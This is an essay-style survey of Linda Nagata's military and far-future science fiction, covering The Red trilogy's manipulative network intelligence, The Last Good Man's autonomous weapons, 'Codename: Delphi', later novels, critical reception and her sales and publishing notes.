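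Neither job requires self-awareness. A program could send out millions of slightly different advertisements, measure which ones bring people closer to buying a car, and send more of those. It would have a goal and keep improving its methods without needing to be aware of itself. If its goal were instead to prevent nuclear war, and it could reach soldiers' implants as well as shoppers' screens, it would look a lot like the Red. The robots in "Nightside on Callisto" are a smaller example. They copy tactics and cooperate in an attack, and Jayne is unsettled by how much this resembles will.

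Andrew Liptak, who reviewed the trilogy for Lightspeed in January 2016, describes the Red as an intelligence but "not necessarily an individual", with parts that may work against one another. Nagata had written similar minds before in *Vast*, where the philosopher cells steer a warship by arguing and nobody in particular is in charge. Readers of *Vast* can follow the argument, but Shelley sees only the results of the Red's decisions. When two of its actions conflict, he can't tell whether it has changed its plan, made a mistake or never had a single plan.

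### The National Security Council vignette

The fullest debate about the Red is in a short piece outside the novels. An organization preparing a strategy paper on future risks and how government might change asked several writers for brief fictional scenes, including one from Nagata about the National Security Council in the world of The Red. The paper never came out, and when the rights returned to Nagata, she posted the scene on her blog in *A Vignette From the Story World of The Red* (Nagata, 2019).

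The council meets in an emergency some time after Coma Day. The engineer who built the bombs has been in a secret, high-security prison, and an outsider has just walked in, murdered him in an interrogation room and apparently killed himself. The President wants to know how this could happen and what else is vulnerable. Six people speak:

| Official | Is the Red real? | What should the government do? |
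|---|---|---|
| President | Doubts it, and treats it as soldiers' folklore | Find the security failure, whoever caused it |
| Secretary of State | No; compares it to a ghost | Offers no policy toward it |
| Vice President | Talks as if it is | Eliminate it |
| National Security Advisor | Yes | Accept that removing it would mean tearing down the Cloud, and civilization too |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Yes, and it has intentions whether or not it is self-aware | Work with or against it case by case, then find a way to control or counter it |
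| Ethicist | Yes, though it need not be self-aware | Study it and learn from it |

The President first mocks the idea of "self-aware cyber ghosts". The ethicist answers that she is treating two claims as one. Complicated adaptive programs could produce everything people attribute to the Red, so a person can believe in the Red without believing that it is conscious. This distinction is useful because it lets the council stop arguing about consciousness and ask what the Red does.

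That is hard too. The Vice President suggests that the engineer was killed to keep him quiet, but interrogators had already got everything out of him. The Secretary suggests that the human killer wanted revenge, and the ethicist points out that hardly anyone will ever hear of it. Perhaps it was a warning, or a chance to fix the prison's security. The ethicist also wonders whether it was a chance to reconsider what the government does in secret. All of these explanations fit. A single act is poor evidence of a goal, and the President concludes that the Red might have several goals and that they may never know any of them.

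The Chairman compares the Red to China and Russia, powers that the United States already watches, bargains with and defends against. The comparison is only partly sound, because foreign governments have officials who can be held to their promises, while nobody at the table knows how to make a deal with the Red. The Chairman himself then drops it, arguing that America has to master the Red first because whoever does will have a silent way into most of the world's systems.

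So the meeting ends with the start of an arms race over the thing that makes *Going Dark* dangerous. His plan also has an obvious weakness, because if the Red can get through almost any defense, it can probably get into the project to control it. Nobody raises the Shell Cities' policy of keeping the Red out, presumably because by this time it is everywhere on Earth.

### What Nagata has said about real AI

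Nagata's characters disagree about the Red, and none of them speaks for her. Her own remarks about AI from that period are brief and cautious. In August 2015 she told the website SF Signal that the term "artificial intelligence" means different things to different people. In an extract she reposted as *SF Signal Interview & Storybundle* (2015), she describes the usual science fiction version as a program that becomes self-aware, starts acting like a human and "thereby becomes a pain in the ass". She didn't think this would be very useful in practice. Moods and ambitions wouldn't help a program do its job, which is a reason not to build such a machine on purpose, but that doesn't rule out one arising by accident, as the Red does.

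In *Mission Complete* that November, she said that "strong" AI, meaning a conscious entity, still looked "as far away as ever". But people were already encountering systems that were clever without being conscious, and she thought it natural for storytellers to ask what would happen if this continued. When asked whether people would come to see AI systems as gods, she answered, "Some might. Who knows?" She had used so much religious language in the first novel because religion is part of American life and because Shelley, in his cynical way, is looking for answers.

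She was similarly careful about connected technology. When the first novel came out, she told Neal that being "linked in" is neither good nor bad in itself, and that it depends on how people use it or let others use it to influence them. The novels are gloomier, since Shelley never agreed to let the Red into his head and could hardly have refused the army's equipment.

Nagata does not seem to have published any view on the AI systems of the 2020s. In *10 Questions with Nebula Award Winner @LindaNagata* (Schneider, 2017), she listed AI, oligarchs and surveillance among things that had been science fiction a few years earlier. In April 2025 she reread *The Red: First Light* and thought it had "held up almost too well", but she had just called the book very political and cynical, so she may have been thinking of its government more than its AI.

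### Reviews and the argument over the ending

Critics generally liked the first book best. Stefan Raets called it a "dark, intelligent, cynical take on military SF" in the Tor.com review that Nagata (2013) quoted on her blog. SF Encyclopedia places the series in the tradition of Joe Haldeman, a Vietnam veteran whose novel *The Forever War* is about soldiers in a futile war. The entry also emphasizes the squad's growing awareness that they are pawns of the defense industry. Nicoll thought Nagata's equipment was more plausible than Haldeman's or the equipment in Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*. Her exoskeletons make soldiers stronger and faster, but a bullet can still kill them.

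Nicoll wasn't sure he believed the novel's claim that soldiers like Shelley are cheaper than robots. He granted that hacked networks would make remote-controlled machines a poor choice, but the generals don't know about the hacking when the book begins. He also thought that the villain could have attacked the Red less dramatically than with nuclear weapons. The vignette strengthens this objection, because if only destroying the whole Cloud would remove the Red, a handful of bombs could never have worked. The villain was rich enough to buy the bombs and could have hired an expert to explain this.

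Liptak's review in Lightspeed is the most substantial because it covers all three books. He disclosed that he had published a related story by Nagata in his anthology *War Stories*, and he had also conducted the *Mission Complete* interview two months earlier. He admired how many subjects the first novel handles at once, from corporate warfare to faith. He thought *The Trials* was one of the few books to deal well with the trauma of soldiers returning from war, but he found the book scattered, more like three short novels than one.

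Liptak's main complaint is that *Going Dark* ends Shelley's story abruptly, which left him wondering what the Red was ultimately trying to achieve and why it chose Shelley. He also felt that the trilogy had been building a case against the few people who endanger the world for their own profit, but stopped short of the revolution this seemed to call for.

Nagata had told him in the interview that *Going Dark* was the hardest of the three to write and that she replotted it constantly. She said there is always a temptation in science fiction to push events beyond plausibility and reach for "an alternate, essentially spiritual dimension", and she wanted to stay with the reality of combat and what it does to a soldier. That focus is a good reason not to reveal the Red's final purpose. A man who takes its orders would be unlikely to learn it, and an AI with no single self may not have one. It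 is a weaker reason for not explaining why the Red chose Shelley, because a soldier who had lost his legs, his career and his old life to that choice would want to know.

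## Later work, 2015 to 2026: autonomous weapons, military readers and a return to the far future

After the Red trilogy, Nagata wanted to write another military thriller. *The Last Good Man* (2017) grew out of her interest in autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a person controlling each step, and in how they could change conflict. She told Browning that she also wanted a twist, and that as soon as she thought of making the main character a middle-aged woman, she knew she had to do it, although it "probably wasn't a great choice" for marketing.

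### *The Last Good Man*

True Brighton is forty-nine, a mother of three and a former Army helicopter pilot who retired when robotic helicopters made her training obsolete. She now directs operations for Requisite Operations, a private military company in Seattle. Its owner, Lincoln Han, is a former special operations soldier who lost an eye and a hand in combat. The company has few employees but many robots, including a swarm of insect-like machines that True calls her "origami army".

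In the opening chapter, a Seattle businessman asks the company to rescue his daughter Fatima, a doctor kidnapped while working for a charity overseas. He can raise $600,000 in two days and knows it isn't enough. Her captor is a gangster who poses as a holy warrior. The company takes the job, and the rescue reveals a connection to True's son Diego, a soldier whose captors tortured him to death eight years earlier. True sets out to learn what happened and soon disagrees with Lincoln about how to bring the culprits to justice. Her husband doubts anything they find will make Diego's death easier to bear.

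Nagata had the premise and the heroine early, but the book, which she was writing in the past tense, felt flat to her for more than 30,000 words. She recalled in a guest essay, *Spark of Life*, that she then happened to read a novel in third person and present tense, tried the same thing, and liked its energy. She wrote new pages in the present tense each day and converted the old ones in the evenings.

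The main concern about autonomous weapons in the novel appears in a passage that Letson (2017) quotes in *Russell Letson Reviews The Last Good Man by Linda Nagata*. True imagines programmers sending machine armies to fight each other where there are civilians but no soldiers. She also imagines a narcissistic leader invading a weaker country without leaving any parents grieving at home, and companies using robots to sell military force to anyone who can pay.

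The thought about parents matters more because True is one of them. The grief of soldiers' families is one of the few things about a war that hurt the government that starts it. Robots could remove that grief without making the war any less deadly for the people being invaded. A robot-powered company for hire is also uncomfortably close to True's own employer. Nagata describes its staff as "white hat" mercenaries who work only for the good guys, but a company with worse clients could buy the same machines, and True's team runs into one. Nagata seems to have had doubts about the business. That August, Nagata (2017) recommended an article on whether mercenaries are really a cheaper way to fight, and told her readers that the answer was "almost certainly" no.

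Reviewers mostly praised *The Last Good Man*. In a starred 2017 review, Publishers Weekly called it "a thrilling novel that lays bare the imminent future of warfare". New York Journal of Books placed Nagata among the coming greats of military science fiction. Barnes & Noble's review, *The Last Good Man Shows Us the Future of Warfare*, found the book closer to an airport novel than her earlier work, though with more depth than that implies.

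Letson and a later reader disagree about how seriously the novel treats the questions it raises. Letson finds that every thrill comes with a realization of the harm involved. A reader's review from eight years later, *'The Last Good Man' by Linda Nagata* (2025), complains that the book briefly raises the question of whether robots should be allowed to kill, then drops it for more shooting. Both could be right, since a thriller can show the harm a weapon does without arguing about whether anyone should have built it. The same reader found the book prescient about the war in Ukraine, and now thinks its robots are a more likely future than the enhanced soldiers of The Red. The resemblance to that war is strongest for drones in general and weaker for machines that choose their own targets, the kind True fears.

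### Counting the preorders

Nagata published *The Last Good Man* through Mythic Island Press and did something few authors do, which was to post her sales figures while they were still coming in. Her goal was 500 preorders before publication on June 20, 2017. Nagata (2017) updated the total every week:

| Date | Total preorders | What had happened that week |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | 31 | Links announced on social media |
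| May 12 | 84 | Email to more than 1,800 newsletter subscribers |
| May 19 | 164 | A blogger's review; probably also Amazon's emails to customers |
| May 26 | 225 | Barnes & Noble review |
| June 2 | 285 | Summer reading lists at Kirkus and The Verge; email to 525 new subscribers |
| June 9 | 377 | First print orders appear in the count |
| June 16 | 542 | Print orders reach 153 |

Nagata had only 389 ebook preorders, so she would have missed her target without the paperbacks. But the ebooks brought in nearly all the money. She earned about $5.55 on a $7.99 ebook and only about $2 on an $18 paperback, because printing single copies on demand is expensive. She expected to receive $2,415 from all the preorders after two or three months, though her per-copy figures add up to slightly more.

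The table also suggests that publicity can have little effect on sales. The book received a starred review and several endorsements from other writers before the campaign ended, but the biggest weekly rise before the print orders appeared was 80 copies. By August it had sold better than anything else she had published independently, but not well enough for her to call it a success.

### "Codename: Delphi" and its military readers

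Nagata had already written about fighting from a distance in "Codename: Delphi", which Lightspeed published in 2014. Delphi is the voice in Shelley's ear in The Red. Shelley narrates the novels, so readers never see the war from Delphi's point of view, and Nagata told Lightspeed that she wrote the story to change that.

In Nagata's *Codename: Delphi*, Karin Larsen, codenamed Delphi, is a handler for soldiers in combat, working from a small room 5,000 miles from the fighting. She took the job to pay off a student loan. She begins the night with three lieutenants, each with a set of colored windows on her screen showing camera feeds, a map of the squad and readings of the soldiers' stress. The windows slide to the center when somebody calls, so she keeps having to leave one emergency for another. She spots a tripwire in front of Lieutenant Valdez, who is hurrying down an alley, then tells Lieutenant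 Deng that the helicopter for a badly wounded soldier is at least forty minutes away. When another handler panics and walks out mid-shift, Karin's supervisor gives her a fourth client, Shelley, whose squad is outnumbered and running out of ammunition.

One of Karin's small drones finds a figure on a rooftop aiming a rifle at Valdez, and Karin tells her to shoot to kill. Valdez, who can see the same video, protests that it's a kid. The software estimates that he is fourteen. Karin tells her again to take the shot, but the boy fires first, and his second bullet hits Valdez's armor.

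Karin, in the safe room, is readier to kill than Valdez, in the alley, because she cares so much about Valdez that she has little concern left for the boy. Critics of remote warfare often complain that distance turns killing into a video game, a comparison Karin hates. She has never lost a soldier and is terrified that she will lose one tonight. In her worst nightmares, she can see an ambush waiting but has lost the voice link she needs to warn her clients.

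Later that night, Shelley attacks a truck loaded with rockets. He decides to go, Karin tells him when to run and when to drop, and a battle AI calculates the angle and pulls the trigger once his weapon is aligned, so it is hard to say which of the three fired the shot. In the later novel *The Last Good Man*, the machines operate with even less human involvement.

Nagata was wary of blaming distance alone for how people behave in war. She told Lightspeed that drone pilots' reactions probably depend more on their personalities and their unit's attitude. A drone pilot directly controls a weapon without being in danger, while a handler like Karin advises somebody who is in danger. The army in the story worries that handlers will become too attached rather than too detached, so it gives them codenames to keep the relationship formal.

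She was also unsure that soldiers ought to feel the full weight of what they do. Society asks them to kill and then to live with it for the rest of their lives, and the US Army had looked into treatments soon after combat that might reduce later trauma. Nagata didn't think this counted as desensitization, but she admitted that "the argument could be made". The timing seems important, because a treatment given afterward can't affect a decision the soldier has already made, although it might affect the next one. Shelley's skullnet alters his feelings while he is deciding. Nagata added that people at home could become desensitized too, and that this "should be a major concern as well"; True's invasion without grieving parents is an extreme case of that desensitization.

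The story found readers in the defense world. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, reprinted it in *War Stories from the Future*, a collection of fiction and art edited by Cole (2015). General Martin Dempsey, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until that September, wrote the introduction. He thought science fiction was valuable because it gave officers a "mental laboratory" for problems they might face, including ethical ones, not because of its predictions. He argued that a writer who gets the future right was either too cautious or lucky. He urged officers to challenge the authors' conclusions and refute them if they could.

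In 2022 the US Air Force Academy asked Nagata for a book that its entire first-year class would read. She put together *Attitude and Other Stories*, and the academy issued it to the new cadets during their summer training. According to Nagata's page for the book, it contains "Codename: Delphi", "Nightside on Callisto", four other stories and an excerpt from *The Last Good Man*, her novel about a pilot whom robots had replaced.

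In *USAFA Experience*, Nagata (2022) reports that one cadet called the book the best part of boot camp, though she doubted that it had much competition. She visited the academy that fall during a two-day event on space and future conflict, and ran a writing workshop. The selection was an honor, but it doesn't show that the Air Force shared her views or changed any plans because of them. The academy chooses a broad range of books, and has also given new cadets George Takei's graphic memoir of his childhood in a wartime camp for Japanese Americans, according to NextShark's *Air Force Academy Encourages New Cadets to Read George Takei*.

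### "The Martian Obelisk" and *Pacific Storm*

Nagata kept "The Martian Obelisk," her most honored story since "Goddesses," in a folder for several years because she thought it was too grim. In the fall of 2016, when it now seemed to her to fit the times, she took it out and revised it. Ellen Datlow, who had bought "Goddesses" seventeen years earlier, accepted it for Tor.com, which published it on July 19, 2017.

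In *Hugo Finalists*, bibliogramma (2018) describes the ecological breakdown, failing infrastructure, drug-resistant disease and scattered violence in the story as "a series of slow apocalypses". An architect named Susannah has a last great commission, to build a monument on Mars by remote control from Earth, using materials from an abandoned colony. The monument is meant to stand for thousands of years after no one is left on Earth to remember it. Nagata agreed with a reader who called the story "starkly hopeful".

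The story won the 2018 Locus Award for best short story (Locus, 2018). It was also a finalist for the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year. *Announcing the 2018 Hugo Award Winners* (2018) lists it among six short stories. The winner was Rebecca Roanhorse's "Welcome to Your Authentic Indian Experience™", which had placed below Nagata's story in the Locus poll. Nagata had not been on a Hugo ballot before, thirty-one years after her first published story, and she called herself "a bit of a late bloomer". The story was also a finalist for the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, which covers short science fiction of any length (Locus, *2018 Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award Finalists*, 2018).

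*Pacific Storm* (2020) is a near-future thriller set closer to home, in Honolulu. A Category 5 hurricane wrecked the islands a decade earlier, and the federal government has largely given up governing them. The heroine, who works in security, is tracking an "Expected Perpetrator", a label that suggests somebody is forecasting crimes, when she gets caught up in a Chinese plan to take over the state, according to SF Encyclopedia. Much of Nagata's earlier fiction sends American power or technology into poorer countries, but here Americans live in a place that their government has largely abandoned and outsiders want to control. Nagata hoped to produce the audiobook herself, using a narrator with a Hawaii accent.

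She returned to the same setting in "Ride", a short story that Slate commissioned and published in 2021. She had said she was finished with short stories for the time being, but she accepted two commissions that year because they were "too good to pass up", as she wrote in *Archive for the 'General' Category*. Issues.org, which the National Academy of Sciences and Arizona State University publish, republished "Ride" in spring 2025.

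### Inverted Frontier

In 2019, twenty-one years after *Vast*, Nagata went back to the universe of the Nanotech Succession with *Edges*, the first book of the Inverted Frontier series. Urban, one of the travelers from *Vast*, returns to Deception Well in command of *Dragon*, a captured alien warship. He recruits a company there and sets off for the Hallowed Vasties, the old center of human civilization. People there once enclosed stars in Dyson spheres to capture their energy, but the spheres have since broken apart.

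The series title suits the journey because the explorers live on the frontier and travel toward a center nobody knows, the reverse of the usual direction in science fiction. They want to find out what destroyed the center and whether anything survived.

Nagata's reasons for going back seem to have been partly practical. In September 2017 she wrote that she was 44,000 words into a novel "in an existing story world" and had done enough work that she felt she ought to finish it. She didn't name the book, but the timing fits *Edges*. She also had more to explore in the original idea. She told Browning that both series began with the question of what the world might look like if only some people had very advanced nanotechnology. Ruins the size of solar systems let her explore that question on a much larger scale. The new books also helped her promote the old ones. Less than two weeks after the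 third came out, she told its readers about an ebook containing all four Nanotech novels.

In *Silver*, published in November 2019, a broken god named Lezuri drives Urban off *Dragon* and heads for a ring-shaped world he made at the height of his power. Urban gets there first. It is Jubilee's world from *Memory*, with its nightly silver fog. Urban is more or less the informed outsider *Memory* lacked, although he has very little time to work out what the silver is before Lezuri arrives.

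Some readers of *Edges* were angry that it wasn't the kind of space adventure they expected. It has no galactic empires, humanlike aliens or quick interstellar wars, and no ship travels faster than light. Nagata (2019) answered that this speed limit was "kind of the point of the series", because the galaxy is so big. She displayed a fan's remark that all her books were "alien and disturbing" on the front page of her website. She admitted that it was flattering, but said she had put it there as a warning.

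*Silver* completed the story that *Edges* began, and Nagata said readers would decide whether the series went on. That month she turned fifty-nine and wrote that she was "still in the hunt for my breakout book". She then planned three more volumes and commissioned all three covers from Sarah Anne Langton, though she had barely any idea what the last two would be about. *Needle* followed in July 2022 and *Blade* in March 2024.

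In *Blade*, the fleet has reached the region where something also called a Blade cut into living worlds from another dimension and tore them apart. The telescopes show signs of life among the ruins, but *Griffin*, a second captured warship flying far ahead, has stopped answering. Nagata (2024) explains in *Archive for the 'Publishing' Category* that a colder copy of Clemantine, Urban's lover, pilots *Griffin*, and that Urban fears the ship's original alien mind has retaken control. The danger goes back to *Vast*, in which the crew disguised their ship by covering its hull with the enemy's philosopher cells. *Griffin* is a more extreme case, because the explorers depend on a machine built to exterminate life and can't tell from a distance whether it still obeys them.

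### After *Blade*

*Blade* was slow to write, and Nagata learned to be happy with 500 words a day. She finished the first draft in September 2023 and sent a revised version to Judith Tarr, still her editor a decade after *The Red: First Light*. A year after publication, she reported that the book had done "reasonably well in the indie marketplace". It got few reviews, which she thought was normal for the fourth book of a series by a writer who wasn't famous.

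By then Nagata was burned out. In March 2025, she told her newsletter subscribers that she had taken a long sabbatical, and that writing a new novel always feels nearly impossible to her until she finishes the first draft. She had made a good start on the fifth and last Inverted Frontier book but wasn't writing regularly, and she said the political climate was slowing her down too. While writing *Blade*, she hadn't looked at news or email until she finished the day's work, and she planned to return to that rule.

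Early that year, she found comfort in rereading her own fantasy trilogy, the Wild, which she had spent years writing and rewriting until she was finally satisfied. It begins with *The Snow Chanter* and follows three young warriors through a land of nature spirits corrupted by malevolence.

In June 2025 she said she was in "a fallow period" and that progress on the fifth book was still slow, "but it will get there". Her blog then had no new posts for seven months, until she wrote in January 2026 about clearing out her old files. In February she reported that Bookshop.org, an online store that supports independent bookshops, could now sell her ebooks as well as her paperbacks, and on February 13 she recommended a novel by Anthony Doerr. None of these posts mentioned the fifth book.
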